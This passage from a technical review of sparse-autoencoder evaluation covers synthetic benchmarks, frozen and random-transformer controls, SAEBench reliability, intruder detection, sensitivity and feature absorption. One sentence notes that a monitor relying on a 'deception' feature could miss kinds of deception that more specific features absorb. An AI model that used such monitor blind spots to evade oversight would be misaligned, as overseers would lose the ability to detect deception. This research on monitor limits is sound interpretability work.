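$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Matryoshka SAEs, the best type, reached an average $F_1$ of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true answers reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

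Artificial data can also expose errors that good reconstruction would hide in a real model. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time and subtract each feature's contribution before choosing the next. They had the best reconstruction of the five types tested, but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more of the variance but matched the true features less well, because they used accidental overlaps between directions.

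Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Its activations are sums of feature directions by construction, which is the assumption behind SAEs, so a type of SAE that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model. In support, they point out that on real models too, Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests despite poor reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit SAEs show the reverse pattern. But an SAE that passes may still fail on a real model whose features are not single directions. A failure also depends on choices such as the number of features and the strength of their correlations, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how to set these.

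A failure can also come from the training settings. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench, BatchTopK's average best cosine with the true features was 0.32 with 20 active features and 0.49 with 100. TopK's averages were 0.64 and 0.83. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs, including BatchTopK SAEs, on the same artificial model with its recommended settings, and their average matched cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The two papers' averages may not be strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that BatchTopK's near-total failure is not inherent in the method.

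### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues designed three controls for real activations. Each control fixes part of the SAE at random values and trains the rest as usual. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs trained on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. These SAEs have 73,728 features, 160 of them active at a time.

| Version | What training can change | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
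|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The encoder, and decoder directions as long as they keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | The encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | The decoder and the activation thresholds | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing finds the single feature that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures how accurately that feature classifies new texts. Guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing copies feature strengths from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and tests whether the model then places Paris in Japan while its other answers about Paris stay the same. The score averages the edit's success at changing the target fact and its success at leaving the other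 facts unchanged.

In the paper's headline comparison, the controls scored 0.87 on labels against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single control achieved all three scores, because the sparse probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the other two from the soft-frozen decoder. Across two models, three layers and two SAE types, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each version had only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the controls are equally good.

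At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the edits hardly worked with any SAE, so the near-ties in causal editing there cannot show which features are better. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would fail completely on the target fact and succeed completely on the others. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in these layers, and one control on Llama 3 scored 0.485 even though it had collapsed so badly that it explained none of the variance.

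The soft-frozen decoder is the most impressive control and also the hardest to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within reach of any of the 73,728 random starts is below 1 in $10^{315}$, and conclude that SAEs can score well without learning meaningful directions. However, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of up to $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ with a direction at right angles to that start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can therefore align substantially with a true feature without matching it. A stricter version of the control, which answers part of this objection, required decoder directions to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with their start. This lowers the 0.6 limit to 0.31, yet sparse probing scores fell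 only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68.

For label scores, the decoder matters much less than the encoder, which determines when a feature is active. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that every feature still fired at the right times but added some other feature's direction to the activations. The average label score was 0.790 before and after. As this result would suggest, label scores also stay high when the decoder is soft-frozen and the encoder is free to learn. Strengthening a feature to change a model's behaviour, however, uses the decoder direction, which the label score does not test.

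The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for labels, and here the scores did fall. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Because the frozen encoder's directions are random, even that 30% shows that a single feature can get a good label score without any learning about what it should respond to.

### SAEs on random transformers

Another control trains the whole SAE but randomizes the language model underneath it. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 with the shuffled one-layer model described earlier. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to many layers of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version used the models' original untrained weights. Two others replaced the trained weights with random numbers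 of the same mean and variance, but only one of them also replaced the embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before any other processing. A fourth version kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different vector every time it appeared.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to predict whether marked tokens in new texts activated the feature. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the random models overlapped with those of the trained model, while the noise version scored close to chance. The label scores separated trained from random versions better in the smallest models, where the random versions scored lower.

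Random models can produce high label scores because they preserve the identity of tokens. Suppose the embeddings are sparse sums of directions, $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\mathbf{z}$, which has the same sparse $\mathbf{z}$ but different directions. A transformer also has non-linear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that a random network preserves this sparse structure and may make it sparser. They leave open which effect matters more. In either case, all occurrences of a word still produce similar activations, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word, except in the noise version, which removes this consistency.

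The examples fit this explanation. In one random model, a feature fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Others fire on "Fest", "papers" or "small". To measure the pattern, Heap and colleagues calculated each feature's share of activation $p_t$ on every token $t$ and took the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

which is 0 if the feature fires on one token only and grows as its activation spreads over more. In the trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers. In the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. Features with both high entropy and a good label score appeared only in the trained model. The average label score hides this difference, although it is visible in the individual features.

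SAE researchers made much the same point when the paper first appeared, in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter attributed the similar scores to single-token features, which are easy to label. Another blamed the evaluation method and would bet that features from random networks are much worse. A third was not surprised, arguing that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. The thread also quotes Bricken and colleagues, who could make little sense of the shuffled model's multi-token features and concluded in 2023 that training gives a model's activations more structure than the text alone provides.

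Heap and colleagues do not dispute this. They say their results show only that a high average label score does not prove success, and not that SAEs miss what trained models have learned. They also cite an earlier study of chess-playing models, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to any one input symbol, so it does not automatically appear in a random network.

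### What a similar score means

If a control scores as well as the real features, the score is not evidence for whatever the control removed. This does not show that the real features are meaningless. The metric may be failing to detect a real difference between the features and the control, or the two may be alike in what it measures, and it takes another metric to find out.

Much of each frozen SAE is still trained. The SAE with a frozen decoder, for example, trains its encoder on 500 million tokens, and the encoder can learn to detect real patterns even though the decoder represents them with random directions. These controls show how high a score can get when one part of an SAE learns nothing, so they set a stricter baseline than a completely random SAE would.

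In the random transformers, the SAE may have found something real and the label may be right. A feature that fires on the word "papers" and is labeled "the word 'papers'" deserves its high score, but it shows only that the input contained the word. The explainer did mislabel the "Stark" feature, describing it as nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something.

Some scores distinguish trained SAEs from random controls better than others. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for image models with an untrained SAE and with random activations. A score that matches features to annotated concepts fell clearly in both controls, while several existing scores barely changed and one even rose for the untrained SAE. However, the concept-based score requires people to annotate the concepts first, which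 limits it to features they already thought to look for.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen controls alongside any new type of SAE and comparing the gap on each score separately, without declaring an overall pass or fail. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly gives each score of agreement between seeds its own random baseline.

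### Auditing SAEBench

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin, one of its developers, audited six of its tests in 2026, checking whether each gives the same result when repeated, distinguishes between SAEs as they train, and agrees with the truth on artificial data.

To measure repeatability, Chanin ran every test five times with different seeds on the same SAE, a 65,000-feature one from Google's Gemma Scope collection. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by at least

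$$|\Delta|^*=t_{0.025,4}\;s\sqrt{2}\approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The factor $\sqrt 2$ is there because both scores are noisy, and $t_{0.025,4}\approx 2.78$ allows for the uncertainty of estimating $s$ from five runs.

| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
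| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Label score, average of 1,000 features | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

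The average label score looks steady over 1,000 features, but averages over smaller samples are noisier. With 200 features from another Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.010, which by the same formula gives a minimum reliable difference of about 0.04. Korznikov and colleagues also scored 200 features, in a single run, so their gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the soft-frozen control may be noise. These data are not enough to conclude that the trained SAE is better or that the two are equal.

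For the training test, Chanin saved copies of SAEs at many points during training and scored them all. One set contained four very different SAEs, and another contained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in their number of nested levels, with three seeds each. Among these similar variants, only 7 of 34 measures showed differences that clearly exceeded the noise from the seed and from when in training the SAE was scored. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, two are sparse probing on the larger set of datasets, and one is causal editing. The label score is not among them, so a researcher who changes one setting and sees the label score rise has little reason to attribute the rise to that change.

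Two tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed outright. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the features most important for recognizing one profession and checks whether classifiers for other professions stay intact. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as the SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

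Tests on artificial data confirmed the problem. Chanin scored the 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, plus a perfect one built from the true features, and computed the rank correlation between each test's scores and how closely the SAEs matched the true directions. With the standard setting of 10 features, targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03. Spurious correlation removal reached 0.65 but ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and with 500 features its correlation was −0.64. Chanin advises against using either test. Sparse probing did better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on most tasks involving features the SAEs could be expected to learn. But on simple tasks with 16 features, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, even though some matched the true directions much better than others.

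The two tests that failed had both passed a random control. When Chanin randomized an SAE's weights and adjusted its threshold to keep the usual number of features active, both scores dropped to almost zero. So a score can distinguish a random SAE from a trained one and still fail to rank trained SAEs correctly.

Chanin could not check the label score against artificial data. The features in SynthSAEBench are random directions that fire at random and have no associated text, so an explainer would have nothing to read and no label could be true or false. Causal editing cannot be checked this way either, because it requires a real language model. That leaves only random controls for checking the label score. Even the SAE with random weights averaged 0.694, compared with 0.790 for the trained one, both measured on 200 features. Training therefore added about 0.10, roughly two and a half times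 the smallest difference that a single run on 200 features can reliably detect.

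## Judging a feature without writing a label

A low label score may be due to the explainer rather than the feature. One way to rule this out is to test the feature without a label. A judge reads texts on which the feature fires and tries to distinguish them from texts on which it doesn't. Errors can still come from the judge or the choice of examples. For instance, if feature 1,207 fires on both drug leaflets and recipes but the sample contains only leaflets, the judge sees a clear pattern of medicine doses and no sign of the recipes.

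### Intruder detection

In intruder detection, the judge sees five short texts and has to pick the one that doesn't belong. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the task from an older test in which people look for the odd word in a list. One trial for one feature works like this:

1. Rank the feature's activating examples by strength and divide them into ten equal groups, or deciles.
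2. Choose a decile at random and draw four examples from it, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens highlighted.
3. Add an intruder, a text that activates other features but not this one. Highlight random tokens in it, about as many as in the real examples.
4. Show the judge all five texts in a numbered list and ask which is the intruder.

The feature's score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over the deciles. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

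Paulo and Belrose tested 56 features from four SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Human judges found the intruder in 65% of all trials and in 78% of trials that used the strongest deciles. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features much as the people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85, though it usually scored them lower. On a set of 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87.

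The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who know far more about SAE features than most people. They also saw few trials per feature, usually 10 to 20. If a feature's true accuracy is 65%, a score from 15 trials has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.65\times0.35/15}$, or about 0.12. The comparison between two people used only 3 to 5 trials per feature, which raises the standard error to about 0.24. With that much noise, a correlation of 0.87 would be surprising if the two had judged different trials, so they probably judged the same ones. In that case, the correlation shows that two people agree about the same texts, but not that a feature would get a similar score on new ones.

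The test can also miss features that respond to different things at different strengths. All four examples come from the same decile, so a feature that responds strongly to medicine doses and weakly to football results could pass every trial. Paulo and Belrose looked for such changes with a variant in which all five texts activate the feature but one comes from a different decile. If a feature responded to the same thing at every strength, the judge would be right only by chance, or 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among four from the strongest decile 51% of the time, so many features do look different at different strengths. With one strong example among weak ones, it was right only about 13% of the time, which is below chance. Perhaps the strong example showed the pattern so clearly that the judge treated it as the most typical of the five.

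### What the judge goes by

A judge can also find the intruder for the wrong reason. Jedryszek and Crook ran intruder detection on a model that predicts the shapes of proteins in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The judge saw stretches of 33 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 141 features in 5,640 trials and was right 34.3% of the time. A simple rule that only compared which amino acids were highlighted was right 36.3% of the time. Claude was right at least 50% of the time on 17 features, and the simple rule also reached 50% on 16 of them.

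In 150 trials, the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the real examples. Claude found the intruder in only 15.3% of these, no better than guessing. Its scores therefore mostly reflected whether a feature fires on one kind of amino acid, and gave no evidence that Claude could recognize a pattern in the surroundings. The prompt's instruction to start with the amino acids probably made this worse.

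In language models, the counterpart is a feature that fires on a single word. The "papers" feature that Heap and colleagues found in a random transformer would easily pass intruder detection, so random controls can still score well when the label is left out. Jedryszek and Crook recommend harder intruders that have the same highlighted amino acid as the real examples. For the "papers" feature, the intruder would have the word "papers" highlighted in a context where the feature doesn't fire. If no such context exists, the feature only detects the word.

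The highlighting can also reveal the intruder. The protein examples were all centred on the point of strongest activation. If the intruder's highlights had been placed at random, a rule based only on highlight positions could have found it 80.4% of the time. Jedryszek and Crook instead copied the positions from another of the feature's real examples, which cut the rule's accuracy to 20.4%. Paulo and Belrose used random highlights, so their judges may have had a similar clue if the active tokens tended to fall in the same place in each text.

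Even the limit on the length of the judge's answer affects its accuracy. On 20 features that each detect a known amino acid, Claude's accuracy was 17% with a limit of 16 output tokens and 97% with a limit of 512. A laboratory that used only the shorter limit would have wrongly concluded that these features were uninterpretable.

### Comparing texts by their embeddings

Intruder detection requires a capable language model and many trials per feature. Paulo and Belrose also tried example embedding scoring, which takes much less compute and uses an embedding model with only 22 million parameters. The model turns each text into one vector, and texts with similar content get similar vectors. If a feature has a clear meaning, the vectors of its activating examples should be closer to each other than to those of other texts.

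Let $\mathbf{e}_i^+$ be the embeddings of $N$ activating examples, all from one decile, and $\mathbf{e}_i^-$ those of $N$ non-activating texts. Let $\mathbf{q}^+$ be the embedding of one further activating text and $\mathbf{q}^-$ that of one further non-activating text. The method calculates how much closer each new text is to its own group than to the other group:

$$\Delta_+=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\cos(\mathbf{q}^+,\mathbf{e}_i^+)-\cos(\mathbf{q}^+,\mathbf{e}_i^-)\Big)$$

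$$\Delta_-=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\cos(\mathbf{q}^-,\mathbf{e}_i^-)-\cos(\mathbf{q}^-,\mathbf{e}_i^+)\Big)$$

If a new activating text has an average cosine similarity of 0.50 with the activating examples and 0.30 with the others, $\Delta_+$ is 0.20. The method computes an AUROC from many such values. The AUROC is the probability that a random activating text looks more like the activating group than a random non-activating text does, so 0.5 is chance level.

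These scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human intruder detection, compared with 0.84 for Claude's. With 56 features, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.25 to 0.66 and 0.74 to 0.90, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small embedding model captures the general subject of a text and is little affected by the highlighted token. For example, newspapers, research papers and identity papers have little in common as subjects, but a person who sees "papers" highlighted in four texts sees the connection at once. Two label-based scores fit this explanation, since the one that highlights tokens had a correlation of 0.69 with the human scores and the one that doesn't had 0.50.

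Researchers also use embeddings to judge features of image models. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a score based on how similar a feature's activating images are, and checked it against the judgments of people who compared pairs of features using 16 images for each. But Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that the score depends on the embedding model. Two images have an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3, and CLIP consistently gave the same SAEs higher scores. Paulo and Belrose's formula is less affected because it subtracts the similarity to non-activating texts, which cancels out any constant excess in similarity.

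Filus and Pokuciński count two images as similar if many of the same SAE features are active on both. They therefore don't need a separate embedding model, but their method uses the SAE's own features to evaluate the SAE.

### Whether a feature fires when it should

All these tests start from texts on which the feature fires, so they can't show where it should fire but doesn't. One of Jedryszek and Crook's features detects the amino acid histidine in a particular sequence of three amino acids. It passed intruder detection, and in proteins that contain the sequence it fired on no other histidine. But it fired in only 9 of the 23 occurrences of the sequence in the corpus.

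In a 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Jermyn and Batson distinguish a feature's specificity from its sensitivity. Specificity is the probability that a concept is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity is the probability that the feature fires when the concept is present. They had Claude rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to concepts such as "transit infrastructure". The features they had previously linked to these concepts mostly did not fire, even on highly relevant snippets. However, this test depends on the label. If "transit infrastructure" is too broad a name for what the feature responds to, the feature may be working correctly.

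In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid using a label. They show GPT-4.1-mini examples of text that activate a feature, 15 in all, and ask it to write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials they also included an automatically written label in the prompt, but the new texts then activated the feature less often, apparently because the labels were too general.

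In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, most of those tested with this method were sensitive, including most of the 1,347 with label scores of at least 0.9. But 82 of those 1,347 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Sensitivity and label score correlated at only 0.24, so a good label score is weak evidence that a feature is sensitive.

Some of the new texts may have failed to activate a feature because they were poor imitations of its activating examples. To check, Tian and colleagues showed annotators a feature's activating examples and one further text, without revealing where it came from. The annotators rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for real activating texts, so most of the failures look genuine. A few failures may not be genuine. Eight features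 with high label scores activated on none of their new texts, and three of these probably failed because the texts opened with the relevant words, which left the model no earlier context.

The 82 insensitive features are 6% of a highly selected group. Tian and colleagues dropped features with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, as well as features that failed to fire on more than a tenth of their own examples after those examples were shortened. This left only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features. The method is therefore of little use for rare features or those that need a long context.

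Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. At a given size, SAEs with more features active at once were more sensitive. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, however, increasing the number of active features from 32 to 128 in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, and quadrupling the size of the SAE made almost no difference. The proposed reason is that a feature that only just makes the top $k$ can drop out after a small change in wording, because other features now have higher activations. Among features closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out when the text was paraphrased, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

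Competition for places can't be the whole explanation, since Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity tended to rise with the number of active features in TopK SAEs too. The studies also measured different things. The GPT-2 study applied its SAE to activations averaged over each text, although it had trained the SAE on single tokens. It also used paraphrases, which can make a feature stop firing even when the feature works correctly. For example, a feature for the word "short" should stop firing when a paraphrase uses "brief" instead. Tian and colleagues' new texts are meant to keep whatever the examples have in common, including any word they share.

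### Feature absorption

One well-understood cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a more specific feature fires instead of a general one on some inputs and carries the general feature's information. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in a Gemma Scope SAE that appears to detect words starting with S. It fires on many such words but not on "short". A second feature fires on "short" instead, and its decoder direction includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the second feature made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short", but had no such effect when the "starts with S" component had already been removed from that feature.

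The training loss rewards this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction $\mathbf{p}$ and "short" by a direction $\mathbf{c}$, where both are orthogonal unit vectors. On the word "short", its activations are $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, and the sparsity penalty is proportional to the total, 2. A single feature with the direction $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt2$ reconstructs the same activations at a strength of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. This reduces the penalty on this word by about 30%, provided the "starts with S" feature stays inactive, because otherwise $\mathbf{p}$ would be counted twice. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but using one feature instead of two lets it activate another.

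Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could fire only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE's version of the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. The group then tested hundreds of SAEs on the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. They found absorption in all of them, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the general feature doesn't fire at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place.

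Absorption doesn't show up in a feature's activating examples. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. Every activating example starts with S, so the feature would look perfect in intruder detection, even if it missed half of the S words. A sensitivity test could detect the missed words, but ten new texts are too few to do so reliably. If each text has a 5% chance of containing a missed word, the feature fires on all ten with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

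Missing "short" is harmless, but a monitor that relies on a deception feature could miss whole categories of deception that more specific features have absorbed. Researchers are still working on absorption in 2026. *C2R* changes SAE training to reduce it, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the measurement from first letters to families of concepts.

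### Recognizing a pattern without naming it

Paulo and Belrose leave out the label for a philosophical reason as well as a practical one. They call a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating from non-activating examples. They reject the assumption that the meaning must also fit into a few words. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) supports them with the broader claim that people cannot put into words the rules by which they name things. For instance, most people can recognize a friend's handwriting but would struggle to describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out.

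Others tie interpretability to explanation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, want explanations of a model to use meaningful terms, with each feature standing for one concept. They count it as evidence of this when a written explanation predicts a feature's behaviour on new text, though they accept that the result also depends on who writes and who judges the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise defines the explanation of a model's activations as the natural-language explanation of the active features, so a feature that nobody can describe adds nothing to it.

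*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* points out that natural language is vague and depends on context, so it is hard to tell what a label such as "words related to" some concept covers. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes inventing new words for the concepts that models use. People could communicate with such a word without defining it. They could test a new word for what a model treats as a good answer, for example, by putting it in their prompts and seeing whether the answers improve.

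Much of the disagreement arises because people use the judgement for different purposes. Researchers can find out whether an SAE produces coherent features by checking whether people recognize the patterns, but they need words to search a million features for one about deception or to tell a colleague what a feature does.

There is only indirect evidence so far on whether many features are recognizable but impossible to describe. Tian and colleagues found features with high sensitivity and low label scores, which means that GPT-4.1-mini could continue a pattern that the label had failed to capture. But they found these features interpretable on inspection and attributed the low scores to the automatic scoring. The protein features suggest that recognizable features can be described. A model wrote descriptions that named the right amino acids for all 17 features that passed intruder detection.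 Jedryszek and Crook could test the claims about context in 16 of these descriptions, and 11 held up. Those features were probably easy to describe, since the judge had mostly passed the ones that fire on a single amino acid. Paulo and Belrose did not ask their judges to describe the patterns they recognized, so their data can't show whether any of the 56 features was impossible to describe.

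## Choosing examples and writing the label

An explainer's only information about a feature comes from its prompt, so the label depends partly on how researchers prepare that prompt. They have to pick a corpus, cut it into texts, select some of the texts on which the feature fires, and mark the active tokens.

### What the explainer sees

Pipelines differ in all of these choices. The table compares OpenAI's 2023 pipeline for neurons, a later one from the research lab Transluce, the open pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, and the one in *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025).

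| Pipeline | Corpus | Activating examples | Marking of active tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Web text used to train GPT-2 | The 5 strongest | Numbers |
| Transluce | Chat logs and web text | 10 to 20 of the strongest | Brackets |
| Paulo and colleagues | Web text | 40 at random from all strengths | Brackets and numbers |
| Puri and colleagues | Web pages, papers, code and books | 5 to 50 at random from the 1,000 strongest | Brackets or numbers |

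Puri and colleagues split their corpus into single sentences averaging 26 tokens. With texts this short, a feature that depends on something earlier in the document, such as who is speaking in a dialogue, would seem to fire at random.

The strongest examples of the invented feature 1,207 all come from drug leaflets. An explainer will write "dosages of medicines" whether it receives 5, 15 or 50 of them, and the extra examples only make this narrow label look better supported.

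Random examples help, but they can still miss rare uses. Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 sentences: 6,000 from leaflets, 3,800 from recipes and 200 from knitting patterns ("cast on 40 stitches"). Five random examples will miss the recipes with probability $0.62^5$, or about 9%. Forty will almost never miss the recipes, but they will miss the knitting patterns with probability $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%. Paulo and colleagues report that labels written from a real feature's strongest examples are more concise but often leave out part of what activates it, while random examples lead to labels that cover more.

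### FADE's experiments on label writing

Puri and colleagues changed one part of their pipeline at a time and labelled 1,000 features from a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features. They used four scores, each with a maximum of 1. Clarity is high if new texts written from the label activate the feature. Responsiveness is high if natural texts that fit the label activate the feature more strongly than other texts do. Purity is high if only texts that fit the label activate the feature strongly. Faithfulness is high if strengthening the feature makes the model write about the labelled concept. The "worked examples" in the table are sample tasks with finished labels that show the explainer what to do.

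| Part changed | Setting | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 5 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| | 15 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| | 50 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Worked examples | 0 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| | 2 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| | 20 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Marking | Brackets | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| | Numbers | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Explainer | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
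| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The explainer makes the biggest difference, mainly because very small models do badly. The 1B model often didn't even follow the required answer format. Among the larger models, a better explainer brings only small gains and can be expensive. EleutherAI found that open models wrote somewhat worse labels than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude would have cost about six and a half times as much as Llama 3.1. The small advantage of numbers over brackets contradicts an earlier finding by Transluce. Scores vary widely between features, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in the averages is weak evidence either way.

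Giving the explainer ten times as many activating examples raised clarity by only 0.04. But all the examples came from the 1,000 strongest, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a wider sample would help. These scores might not reflect the benefit anyway. The label "dosages of medicines" would get perfect scores for clarity, responsiveness and purity on feature 1,207, because leaflets activate the feature more strongly than anything else does. The recipes don't fit the label and activate the feature less, so they would count as evidence for the label.

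Puri and colleagues also scored the labels for the same SAE in Neuronpedia, a public directory of features that many researchers use. Those labels scored 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity, all well below Puri and colleagues' own labels. A keyword count that uses no language model did about as well as the public labels. It picks words that are common in a feature's 15 strongest examples but rare elsewhere, and it scored 0.42, 0.72 and 0.53 on the same measures. The comparison between the Neuronpedia labels and Puri and colleagues' own is less fair, because they had used FADE to improve their prompts and had tuned their method on the layer they tested.

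Labels for neurons in the same layer had higher clarity than labels for SAE features (0.67 against 0.57), but lower responsiveness (0.74 against 0.78) and purity (0.61 against 0.69). The purity result fits the idea that SAE features have fewer unrelated meanings. Puri and colleagues attribute the clarity result to sparse features needing more precise labels. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was "belt". A language model asked to write texts about belts will mostly write about clothing, which does not activate the feature. The prompt may encourage such labels, because it includes instructions to concentrate on the highlighted tokens and ignore the rest of the sentence unless absolutely necessary.

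Part of the neurons' advantage may also come from the test, which compares generated texts with natural sentences. A neuron usually activates to some degree on every text, so a difference in style alone could separate the two groups.

Larger SAEs were harder to label. When the number of features rose from 16,384 to 65,536, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46, and the clarity of the Neuronpedia labels fell from 0.43 to 0.29. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes the right wording harder to find.

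### Labels for what a feature does to the output

All these labels describe when a feature fires. But an active feature also adds its decoder direction to the activations, which can push the model's output towards a different subject. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on text about competition in business and finance and makes the word "war" more likely, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone using the feature to find text about business rivalry needs a label that describes when it fires, but strengthening it to change what the model writes requires knowing that it makes "war" more likely.

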